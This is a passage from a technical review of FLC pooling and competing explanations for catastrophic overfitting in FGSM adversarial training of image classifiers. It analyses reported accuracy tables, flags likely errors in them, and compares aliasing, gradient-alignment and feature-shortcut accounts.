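The exact cut was no better than the blur here. It did better only when the convolutions used circular padding, reaching 84.34% consistency against BlurPool's 65.67%. Keeping three eighths of the frequencies in each direction instead of half lowered accuracy by another 0.5 points, and keeping only a quarter lowered it by 11 points.

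The FLC paper cites neither of these works. It trains the network on adversarial examples and then attacks it, a test missing from both of them.

### Why a blur always leaks

A blur with $L$ weights $h_0,\dots,h_{L-1}$ multiplies a wave that advances by an angle $w$ per sample by

$$H(w)=\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}h_j\,e^{-iwj}.$$

This is a polynomial of degree $L-1$ in $e^{-iw}$, so it has at most $L-1$ roots. The blur can therefore cancel at most $L-1$ frequencies, and the rest get through, possibly weakened. When a CIFAR-10 network first halves its maps, from 32 values across to 16, the blur would have to cancel 15 entries of the spectrum, counting mirror images, to prevent aliasing. A seven-weight filter, about the longest that networks use for this, can cancel six of them. The weights $\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14$ cancel only the alternating pattern, because both of their roots are at that frequency.

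A longer blur does not solve the problem if it is shaped like a Gaussian, the bell curve that such filters approximate. Grabinski and colleagues note in their appendix that the Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, which never reaches zero. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ samples shrinks a wave of frequency $w$ by the factor $e^{-\sigma^2w^2/2}$. In the eight-sample example, $\sigma=1$ leaves 6% of the fast wave and 73% of the slow one. With $\sigma=2$, almost nothing of the fast wave remains, but the slow wave falls to 29%, although the smaller row could have represented it fully.

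The filter that passes everything below the new Nyquist frequency and nothing above it follows from transforming that box back into a row of weights:

$$h[n]=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}e^{iwn}\,dw=\frac{\sin(\pi n/2)}{\pi n},\qquad h[0]=\tfrac12.$$

This is a sinc function. Its weights are 0.5 in the centre, then 0.318, 0, −0.106, 0 and 0.064 on either side. They continue forever, shrinking only in proportion to $1/n$, so no convolution can use all of them. For images, the filter is the product of one sinc along the rows and one along the columns. The paper's appendix instead gives a single sinc of the distance from the centre, which does not correspond to a square crop.

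FLC pooling avoids the infinite filter because the Fourier transform treats a finite row as if it repeated forever. The filter's weights wrap around the row, and those that land on the same position are added together. For eight samples, the resulting weights are 0.5 at the centre, 0.302 at distance one, −0.052 at distance three, and zero at distances two and four. Every output value therefore depends on positions all along the row. The sharp frequency cut also causes ripples beside edges, which Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) later tried to remove in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*.

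### What the cut takes away from an attacker

With FLC pooling, an attacker cannot raise every value of the smaller map by $c$ by changing only a quarter of the pixels. Alternating patterns no longer fold onto the average of the output, which now depends only on the input's zero-frequency entry, so the attacker has to brighten every pixel by $c$. The crop also removes the $\pm8/255$ ripple before it reaches the line-detecting filter that previously turned it into a uniform shift of $16/255$.

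The layer still passes low-frequency changes unaltered. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, it can even let a single output value move further than a stride does. The eight weights above add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.21, so an attacker who matches the signs of the weights can move one output value by $1.21\epsilon$. A bare stride, or any blur whose weights are positive and sum to 1, allows at most $\epsilon$. Cutting frequencies prevents attacks through aliasing but doesn't limit other attacks, and the robustness of naturally trained networks suggests that those are enough to fool them.

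### Without adversarial training, little changes

Grabinski and colleagues first trained PreActResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs, with and without FLC pooling. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test | Standard | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.08 | 94.66 |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 34.08 | 34.65 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 7.15 | 10.00 |
| PGD, $L_2$ budget 0.5 | 6.68 | 11.27 |
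| Common corruptions | 74.38 | 74.70 |

They call both the loss of clean accuracy and the gain in robustness marginal. Under PGD at an eighth of the usual budget, accuracy rose from 7.15% to 10.00%. At the full $8/255$, the standard network scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. They conclude that removing aliasing alone does not make a network robust, and that the network needs adversarial training to deal with the other problems caused by having so many input dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a similar explanation for adversarial vulnerability in 2014.

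Small differences between single runs like these deserve caution. The paper reports 95.08% clean accuracy here for a standard PreActResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples, but 94.78% elsewhere, a gap nearly as large as the drop in clean accuracy that FLC pooling seems to cause. The native robustness gain for this architecture did not recur when Grabinski and colleagues later repeated the comparison over five random seeds with a different attack.

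The FGSM row is a poor measure of robustness because a standard network that keeps a third of its accuracy under one large step loses almost all of it under many small steps with a much smaller perturbation budget.

### FGSM training on CIFAR-10

Grabinski and colleagues ran their main experiments with the training code of Wong and colleagues, which takes one FGSM step of size $10/255$ and then clips the perturbation to the budget of $8/255$. They trained PreActResNet-18 for 300 epochs and WideResNet-28-10 for 200, which is long enough for an ordinary network to collapse, as PreActResNet-18 had done after about 180 epochs in the aliasing study. They evaluated the networks using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, and AutoAttack on the full data set.

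They compared FLC pooling with an ordinary network, an ordinary network with early stopping, and three of the anti-aliasing layers from 2019 and 2020. For PreActResNet-18, the accuracies in percent were:

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.88 | 61.71 | 11.82 | 3.76 |
| BlurPool | 86.24 | 78.36 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
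| Adaptive blur | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02 | 64.16 | 12.13 | 5.92 |
| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 58.25 | 38.41 | 36.69 |

The standard network classified images perturbed by the attack it trained on almost as accurately as clean ones, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. The three anti-aliasing layers did not prevent this. The network with FLC pooling had the lowest accuracy of the six against FGSM but by far the highest against every stronger attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was within two points of its accuracy under PGD, and one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, so gradient masking probably does not explain the result.

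WideResNet-28-10 gave the same ranking at the top, with a smaller lead:

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.67 | 83.64 | 1.64 | 0.09 |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.29 | 56.36 | 31.26 | 28.54 |
| BlurPool | 91.40 | 89.44 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive blur | 91.10 | 89.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 92.19 | 90.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FLC pooling | 84.93 | 53.81 | 39.48 | 38.37 |

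Early stopping now keeps 28.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, so FLC pooling leads it by ten points instead of 33. The lead over early stopping on the smaller network looks inflated, because early stopping kept only 11.82% under PGD in this paper, compared with 39.76% on the same architecture in the group's aliasing study. FLC pooling's 38.41% is also not a new high for FGSM training, since Wong and colleagues had reached 44.01% without changing the pooling, though on their own schedule. The layer seems to prevent the collapse over a long run without a stopping rule or a threshold.

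The paper gives one accuracy per network and no spread over random seeds, which matters when the outcome depends on whether a run collapses. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, a 2022 paper by other researchers, confirmed the central result, reporting that FLC pooling with the original training protocol avoided the collapse at $8/255$ and reached 45.9% robust accuracy. But when Grabinski and colleagues retested PreActResNet-18 over three seeds in 2023, the standard network did not collapse either.

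One entry for wavelet pooling, a rival layer, must be wrong, or at least misleading. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at the small $L_\infty$ budget of $1/255$ is listed as 10.08% on both architectures. For PreActResNet-18, this contradicts the 19.65% in the same row at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by $1/255$ gives an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{3072}/255\approx0.22$, so the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, and accuracy under it should not be higher. The most likely cause is a copying error, which does not affect the comparison at $8/255$.

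### CIFAR-100, where nothing collapsed, and CINIC-10

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and Grabinski and colleagues expect the collapse to come much later there. In 300 epochs, they saw none. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds images from ImageNet, and on it the standard network collapsed again. All networks in this table are PreActResNet-18, with accuracies in percent:

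| Downsampling | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CINIC-10 clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.92 | 15.41 | 11.13 | 87.46 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| Standard, stopped early | 52.09 | 15.51 | 10.88 | 82.79 | 27.55 | 30.76 |
| BlurPool | 52.68 | 16.81 | 12.43 | 87.13 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| Adaptive blur | 52.08 | 18.68 | 6.05 | 90.21 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 55.08 | 18.36 | 13.76 | 88.81 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
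| FLC pooling | 54.66 | 19.83 | 15.40 | 82.56 | 36.28 | 49.61 |

The CIFAR-100 results better show what anti-aliasing does apart from preventing a collapse. FLC pooling gains 4.3 points over the standard network under AutoAttack and 2.7 points in clean accuracy. Wavelet pooling gets more than half of the robustness gain and slightly more clean accuracy, and it beats FLC pooling under the $L_2$ attack, 27.51% to 26.30%. So where FGSM training works without anti-aliasing, removing all aliasing brings a modest improvement, part of which can be had by removing only some of it.

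The adaptive blur is an exception that the paper does not discuss. Its accuracy is 9.77% under FGSM but 18.68% under PGD, although PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM's single step. AutoAttack cuts accuracy to 6.05%. Either PGD stalled on this network, as it does under gradient masking, or one of the numbers is a mistake.

The FLC results on CINIC-10 have a similar problem. Accuracy under AutoAttack (49.61%) is 13 points higher than under PGD (36.28%) and 11 points higher than under plain FGSM (38.39%), and the early-stopped network shows a smaller version of the same reversal. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack was optimised for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which would make it weaker on CINIC-10. That seems unlikely, because Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to work without tuning. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit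 on a network's true robustness, since a better attack can lower it, so the robust accuracy of FLC pooling on CINIC-10 is at most 36.28%. That figure is still far above the standard network's 1.31% and about nine points above early stopping.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling for 150 epochs, using FGSM with a budget of $4/255$. They compared it with four networks from RobustBench:

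| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| FGSM training, Wong and colleagues | 55.62 | 26.24 |
| FGSM training with FLC pooling | 63.52 | 27.29 |
| Multi-step training, Robustness library | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| Multi-step training, Salman and colleagues | 64.02 | 34.96 |

Robust accuracy is about one point higher than that of Wong and colleagues, and clean accuracy is about eight points higher. Multi-step training still does better, and Salman and colleagues' network is more accurate on both measures.

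The one-point lead is uncertain because the caption lists AutoAttack and the column heading lists PGD. RobustBench reports accuracies under AutoAttack, so the four borrowed figures were probably measured with it. If the figure for FLC pooling was measured with PGD, which is usually the weaker test, the lead could disappear. The comparison also lacks a ResNet-50 with ordinary strides and the same 150-epoch schedule, so the gain in clean accuracy could come from the schedule as easily as from the pooling. The ImageNet result shows that the method works at this scale, but not how much the pooling layer contributes.

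### Training time

The case for FGSM training rests on speed, so the cost of the extra Fourier transforms matters. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, an epoch of CIFAR-10 training with PreActResNet-18 took these times:

| Training | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 14.6 |
| FGSM with early stopping | 27.3 |
| FGSM with FLC pooling | 34.5 |
| PGD | 115.4 |
| AWP | 179.4 |
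| MART | 180.4 |
| TRADES | 219.4 |

The last three are more elaborate forms of multi-step adversarial training. FLC pooling adds 26% to the time of FGSM training. The paper's introduction describes the method as "around five times" faster than earlier defences, which is true of AWP and MART, but PGD training takes only 3.3 times as long. On ImageNet, FLC pooling and strided convolution both take 67 minutes per epoch of FGSM training. The paper attributes the equal times to other factors, probably such as image loading, that determine the total time at that scale.

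The same table has a column for accuracy under AutoAttack, but at least two of its entries are PGD accuracies. It lists 38.41% for FLC pooling and 11.82% for early stopping, which match the PGD results above, where AutoAttack gave 36.69% and 3.76%. A table of model confidences in the appendix repeats the error. The AutoAttack column also lists 40.35% for PGD training, 46.91% for TRADES and 49.43% for AWP, and it is unclear which attack produced these. FLC pooling takes less than a third of the time of PGD training, and its accuracy is within two points if these are also PGD accuracies, but nearly four points lower if they are AutoAttack accuracies.

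The multi-step baselines may also be weaker than they need to be. The PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 in the group's aliasing study reached 56.37% under PGD, far above the 40.35% here, though the attack settings may differ. MART reaches only 55.49% clean and 8.63% robust accuracy, which suggests that the settings did not suit it. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that the methods' original developers may report different numbers because they used different settings.

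### Black-box attacks, corruptions and shifts

Because PGD and AutoAttack rely on gradients, as FGSM does, Grabinski and colleagues also tried attacks that don't use the target's gradients. They ran Square Attack at a budget of $1/255$ and reused adversarial images that had fooled other networks. On CIFAR-10, the PreActResNet-18 with FLC pooling scored 81.40% under Square Attack, compared with 77.58% for early stopping and 80.25% for the published network of Wong and colleagues. Both attacks are easier tests than AutoAttack at $8/255$, since the first uses a small budget and the second was aimed at different networks. On WideResNet-28-10, the published networks used for comparison, some of which had extra training data, scored about 85% to 88%, against 81.06% for FLC pooling.

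On images with common corruptions, FLC pooling raised the accuracy of the FGSM-trained PreActResNet-18 from 71.81% to 76.15%. The paper also claims a substantial gain for WideResNet-28-10, but FLC pooling's 75.44% is an improvement only over the standard network with early stopping (72.55%). The collapsed standard network scored 77.33%, so higher accuracy on corrupted images did not go with greater resistance to attacks here.

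AutoAttack fooled the standard FGSM-trained network with fine, high-frequency changes to the image, while against the network with FLC pooling it altered the image's broad structure. The group had already found the same difference between non-robust and robust networks with ordinary strides, so it is not specific to FLC pooling.

For shift consistency, Grabinski and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples:

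| Downsampling | Clean accuracy (%) | Shift consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78 | 86.48 |
| BlurPool | 95.04 | 86.19 |
| Adaptive blur | 94.97 | 91.47 |
| FLC pooling | 94.66 | 94.46 |

FLC pooling scores eight points higher on shift consistency than BlurPool, which does no better than a standard network. Grabinski and colleagues guess that BlurPool suits images larger than CIFAR-10's, which are 32 by 32 pixels. But in Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, a blur raised the consistency of a VGG network by ten points, so the architecture or the choice of filter may matter more than image size. Singla and colleagues had warned that shift invariance can reduce robustness, but in these experiments the most shift-consistent layer was also the most robust after FGSM training.

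### Putting the high frequencies back

FLC pooling throws away three quarters of the spectrum at every downsampling step, and some of that might have been useful. Grabinski and colleagues tested this by adding a second path around the layer. In one version, the second path downsampled the map in the ordinary way, with a stride, and the network added the result to the output of FLC pooling. In the other, it first removed the low frequencies with a high-pass filter, then applied a stride of two to what remained. The accuracies come from FGSM training on CIFAR-10:

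| Downsampling | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 38.41 | 34.6 |
| FLC pooling plus high frequencies | 85.38 | 38.02 | 45.2 |
| FLC pooling plus ordinary downsampling | 85.37 | 38.30 | 35.4 |

Clean accuracy rose by about half a point and robust accuracy did not improve, so they kept the simpler layer. They took this as evidence that the discarded frequencies are not needed.

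The experiment also suggests that aliasing alone is not enough to cause catastrophic overfitting. Both second paths bring aliasing back into the network, since each applies a stride to a map that contains high frequencies. In the high-pass version, nearly everything that reaches the smaller map by that path is aliased. Yet neither network collapsed, and both lost less than half a point under PGD.

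Training may have switched the second path off, however. Each variant adds only 0.004 megabytes to the model, enough for about a thousand weights, or roughly one per channel at each downsampling step. The network could use these weights to reduce the aliased signal wherever it does harm. Grabinski and colleagues do not report the aliasing measure or the size of these weights for the two networks, either of which would show how much aliased content remained.

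## 2020 to 2026: does aliasing cause catastrophic overfitting?

Two findings link aliasing to catastrophic overfitting. Aliasing jumps when FGSM training collapses, and networks with FLC pooling did not collapse at a budget of 8/255. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that networks lose robustness when they overfit to high frequencies, and that strides make this overfitting easier. Other researchers had been explaining and preventing the collapse since 2020 without looking at downsampling, and their experiments test the aliasing explanation.

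### Random starts and corners

Plain FGSM changes every value by the full budget, so its perturbations lie at the corners of the permitted cube. Wong and colleagues guessed that a network trained only on corners overfits to them. They had noticed that "free" training, which does produce robust networks, starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbation, and reasoned that any start other than zero might work. On CIFAR-10, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than a random start. Lengthening the step after a random start from 8/255 to 10/255 raised the accuracy to 46.06%. A step of 16/255, which ends at a corner from any starting point, brought back the collapse.

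Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this guess. They trained a network with ten-step PGD but moved each perturbation to a corner. It reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners did not lower this accuracy when the corners came from several steps.

They explain the random start differently, as a way of shrinking the perturbation. With a uniformly random start, a step of size $\alpha$ between 0 and $2\epsilon$, and clipping to the budget, the average squared change per value is

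$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}.$$

For $\alpha=1.25\epsilon$, this is $0.79\epsilon^2$, which at a budget of 8/255 matches a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore ran FGSM with that smaller step and no random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

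The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that it helps a network recover from collapses, not avoid them. In the supporting experiment, training used plain FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust.

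### When one gradient is no longer enough

A single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, which means that the loss is linear there. To measure how close a network comes to this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at an image $x$ with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy $x+\eta$:

$$\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\bigr).$$

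They average this cosine over images and call it gradient alignment. It is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are unrelated.

When they trained a PreActResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Adversarial examples still existed, but a single step no longer found them, so training no longer penalised the network for having them.

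Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of $\lambda(1-\cos)$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Training must differentiate the gradients, so it takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training. With the penalty, PreActResNet-18 kept its ordinary strides and did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, or in further runs at 24/255 and 32/255. Strides that can alias are therefore not enough to cause a collapse, although GradAlign may also reduce aliasing, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure.

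In their ImageNet runs with the short schedule of Wong and colleagues, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even without GradAlign. The ImageNet result for FLC pooling, at 4/255, is therefore weak evidence that the layer prevents collapse on that dataset.

Aliasing can make FGSM fail only in combination with a non-linear operation such as a ReLU, because aliasing itself is linear and only adds parts of the spectrum together. A network made entirely of convolutions and strides would compute each class score as a linear function of the image, however badly it aliased, so one FGSM step would find the allowed change that lowers a score most. In a network with ReLUs, aliasing might, for example, carry high-frequency noise into later layers, where the noise switches ReLUs on and off.

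### A collapse in a single layer

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the collapse in a much smaller network, with four 3-by-3 filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6, with the same drop in gradient alignment and PGD accuracy as the deep network. One of its filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. The filter's weights kept growing, along with the weights that carry its output to the final layer. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

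For a network with a single filter, the reason is easy to calculate. Let $u_i$ be the weight that the final layer gives to position $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the ReLU there is on for the clean image and 0 if it is off. Let $b_i$ be the same for the noisy image. Then the alignment is

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2 b_i}}.$$

Suppose there are 100 positions with equal weights. On a smooth image, an edge detector with a slightly negative bias might switch on at only two of them. If a little noise makes it switch on at 50, including those two, the alignment is $2/\sqrt{2\cdot 50}=0.2$. A filter that responds to broad brightness gives larger outputs, which the same noise rarely pushes across zero. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

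It is unclear whether this small network downsamples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say it has no pooling layer but do not give its stride. Their theoretical analysis assumes patches that do not overlap, which for 3-by-3 filters means a stride of 3. They also simulate a network with 100 patches, which they say resembles the trained one. On a 32-by-32 image, a stride of 3 gives 100 patches, whereas a stride of 1 gives at least 900. The trained network may therefore have used a stride of 3, skipping eight of every nine filter positions, but it may also have used a stride of 1 and not downsampled at all.

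The loss of alignment does not require a stride in either case, because the noise flips each ReLU independently of whether the network evaluates its neighbours. The stride could still affect which filters the network learns, so only a run with a stated stride of 1 could show that a network can collapse without downsampling.

The Laplace filter also suggests why aliasing might rise during a collapse without causing it. The line detector in the first section amplified the fastest ripple in the same way, and the stride then folded it. If a strided network learns such filters for any reason, its aliasing measure will rise. The measure also grows with the filter's weights. The jump in aliasing that Grabinski and colleagues saw is therefore what one would expect as a by-product if the network was learning to amplify noise.

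### Noise, strides and blurs

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) interprets gradient alignment as a measure of how sensitive a network is to random noise. Adding noise to the training images made the loss more linear, but Cutout, CutMix and Mixup, which cover, swap or blend parts of images, did not.

Noise sensitivity may link the two explanations. Independent noise at each pixel has equal power at all frequencies, so about three quarters of its power is at frequencies too high for a map of half the height and width to represent. Downsampling with a stride alone aliases all of that power into the smaller map, so the noise stays as strong as before. FLC pooling removes it, which roughly halves the noise amplitude, so fewer ReLUs in the next layer should switch on or off.

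However, small blurs reduce white noise even more than FLC pooling does. Zhang's three-weight blur, applied along rows and columns, leaves only three eighths of the noise's amplitude, yet networks with BlurPool collapsed in the tests by Grabinski and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since real feature maps are not white noise and the two layers sit in different places in the network. Still, FLC pooling probably does not succeed simply by passing on less noise.

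### Inducing the collapse by changing the images

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, by Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), asks why the loss becomes non-linear in the first place. Their method is to change the training data and see whether a collapse follows. To each image $x$ of class $y$, they add a pattern $v(y)$ that depends only on the class:

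$$\tilde x=x+\beta\,v(y).$$

The patterns come from the lowest-frequency waves of the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. The waves are rounded to $+1$ and $-1$, so the strength $\beta$ is the size of the change to each value. Anyone who knew the ten patterns could classify the images without looking at the objects.

FGSM training of a PreActResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images does not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, so a collapse there could be attributed to the added patterns. Weak patterns made little difference, and strong ones gave nearly perfect robustness because an attacker could not erase them. Training collapsed when the pattern strength $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced collapses this way on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two versions of ImageNet, with WideResNet-28-10, and with $L_2$ attacks.

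A simple two-class case shows why the middle range is special. Let the pattern be a vector $u$ of length 1, added with strength $\beta$ to images of one class and subtracted from images of the other. Suppose the score $u\cdot x$ of every original image lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. A classifier that uses only the pattern computes a score of $u\cdot x+\beta$ or $u\cdot x-\beta$. It is always right if $\beta>\gamma$, and it withstands any $L_2$ change smaller than $\beta-\gamma$. If the budget is larger than that, the classifier must also use the original image's content to stay robust.

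To see which features networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the patterns, without the patterns, and with patterns assigned to the wrong classes. They set $\beta$ to 8/255 and $\epsilon$ to 6/255. The network trained without attacks relied only on the patterns. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original images. The FGSM-trained network used both until about epoch 8, when its robust accuracy fell to zero and it also began to rely only on the patterns.

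They also tracked the curvature of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher.

From this, they propose that a network needs to combine easy features, such as the patterns, with harder ones to become robust, which makes it more non-linear. Once it is non-linear enough, they argue, FGSM no longer finds adversarial examples, and the network can reduce its training loss with the easy features alone. They call the collapse a learning shortcut.

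In a control experiment, they first removed from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns. In the two-class example, this makes $\gamma$ zero, and a linear classifier can use the patterns without interference. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ they tried produced a collapse. They also constructed a family of tasks in which linear classifiers can be accurate but not robust, and a robust classifier must add a highly non-linear feature to the simple one.

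These networks all had the same strides, so a difference in downsampling cannot explain why only some collapsed. Aliasing may still have contributed. Rounding a smooth wave to $+1$ and $-1$ produces a square wave, which contains a wave of three times the frequency and about a third of the strength. Random patterns, which also induced the collapse, are rich in high frequencies. After the collapse, FGSM's perturbations moved to high frequencies, as Grabinski and colleagues had seen on ordinary images.

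GradAlign prevented the induced collapse when its penalty was strong enough, and so did N-FGSM, a noise-based method by de Jorge and colleagues. N-FGSM prevents collapse while using larger perturbations, which casts doubt on the idea that random starts work by shrinking the perturbation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not test FLC pooling on the images with added patterns. That test would have shown whether aliasing contributes to collapses of this kind.

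In their test on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. High accuracy under PGD alone therefore does not prove that training has avoided a collapse.

### Filtering the images instead of the feature maps

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested the suggestion that aliasing causes the collapse. They removed the highest frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images and then trained networks with ordinary strides, once with FGSM and once with ten-step PGD. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over three seeds, and the robust ones are under PGD with 50 steps:

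| Budget | Training | Robust, original images | Robust, filtered images | Clean, original images | Clean, filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | FGSM | 0.0 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 50.6 | 49.7 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| 16/255 | FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| 16/255 | PGD | 29.2 | 28.4 | 68.0 | 66.9 |

Removing only a few of the highest frequencies prevented the collapse at 8/255. It barely changed PGD training, so those frequencies were of little use to a robust network.

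They filtered the images before training, so FGSM could still add high frequencies and the strides could still alias them. A network can therefore keep its aliasing strides, face high-frequency perturbations, and not collapse at 8/255. The high-frequency content of the images themselves made the difference. This fits the suspicion of Grabinski and colleagues that networks overfit to high frequencies in the data, but it does not show that the network uses these frequencies by aliasing them, because an ordinary edge detector can also pick them up.

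Aliasing may play a different role, through the way the data set was made. CIFAR-10's images were shrunk from larger photographs, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say that aliasing from this shrinking left many non-robust features at high frequencies. If so, a network could learn from aliased detail even if its own downsampling caused no aliasing.

They then trained networks with FLC pooling under their own protocol. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.9%, close to the 47.0% from filtering the images. At 16/255, it was 0.0%, which the original FLC pooling paper did not report. Filtering the images also failed at 16/255, whatever the cut-off.

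Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that features of the filtered images that are robust at 8/255 may not be robust at 16/255, and that a larger budget therefore creates new shortcuts at lower frequencies. They still consider alias-free downsampling promising. Their experiments show only that aliasing and very high frequencies do not cause every collapse.

### Remedies that leave the strides alone

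Most later remedies change the attack, the loss or the weights. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) finds that FGSM training does not collapse with a small step of 4/255, but is more prone to collapse with larger steps when the perturbation starts at zero. Starting from a perturbation tailored to each image can prevent the collapse even with a large step. The paper's method combines a random start, a limit on how sharply the network's output may change, and weight averaging during training.

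Pan's 2026 paper attributes catastrophic overfitting to weight drift that the training loss does not reflect. *SORA* (2026) proposes a second-order attack for fast adversarial training and compares it with the random start and GradAlign, among others. Neither the random start nor GradAlign measures or controls aliasing, so comparing them cannot show whether aliasing matters.

The training recipe also matters when the architecture stays the same. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that FGSM training on CIFAR-100 with a 30-epoch schedule collapses at 6/255. Grabinski and colleagues trained the same type of network for 300 epochs at 8/255 and saw no collapse. The two studies used different FGSM settings, but both networks had strides that could alias.

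### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations differ on what should happen when FGSM training uses a larger budget, a network without strides, or filtered images. The table takes the aliasing explanation in its strict form, that folding at the strides causes the collapse:

| Test | If folding at the strides is the cause | If loss of linearity is the cause | If a feature shortcut is the cause | Result |
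|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC pooling at 16/255 | No collapse | Collapse possible | Collapse possible | Collapse |
| Network without strides | No collapse | Collapse possible | Collapse possible | Not settled: a one-layer network collapsed, but its stride is unknown |
| Filtered images with ordinary strides at 8/255 | Collapse still possible | Depends on the filters learned | No collapse if the shortcut was in the removed frequencies | No collapse |

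The first row is the strongest evidence against the strict form, because the collapse still occurs after the supposed cause is removed. Aliasing that the ReLUs create within each map doesn't easily explain this, because FLC pooling leaves that aliasing in place at 8/255 too, and there it prevented the collapse.

The other two explanations have held up partly because they rule out fewer possible results. Loss of linearity is close to a description of the collapse, since FGSM fails almost by definition when the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget. The evidence that GradAlign prevents the collapse makes this explanation more than a description, but it does not explain why training causes the loss of linearity. The feature explanation does give a reason, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could cause or prevent the collapse by changing the images. On unmodified images, however,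 nobody can list the shortcut features in advance, and the conjecture about 16/255 came after the result.

Recording the aliasing measure during GradAlign training would show whether a network can avoid catastrophic overfitting while aliasing heavily. Recording gradient alignment in a network with FLC pooling would show whether the layer works by keeping the loss linear.

On current evidence, aliasing from strided downsampling is not the general cause of catastrophic overfitting. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, networks collapse even without aliasing, and networks with ordinary strides avoid the collapse when trained with GradAlign or on filtered images. Aliasing probably contributes at moderate budgets such as 8/255, where FLC pooling prevented the collapse in two groups' experiments. Even there, preventing aliasing may be only part of how FLC pooling works, because it also removes high-frequency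 features that the network could otherwise use.

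## Late 2022: removing aliasing from activations too, as a defence without adversarial training

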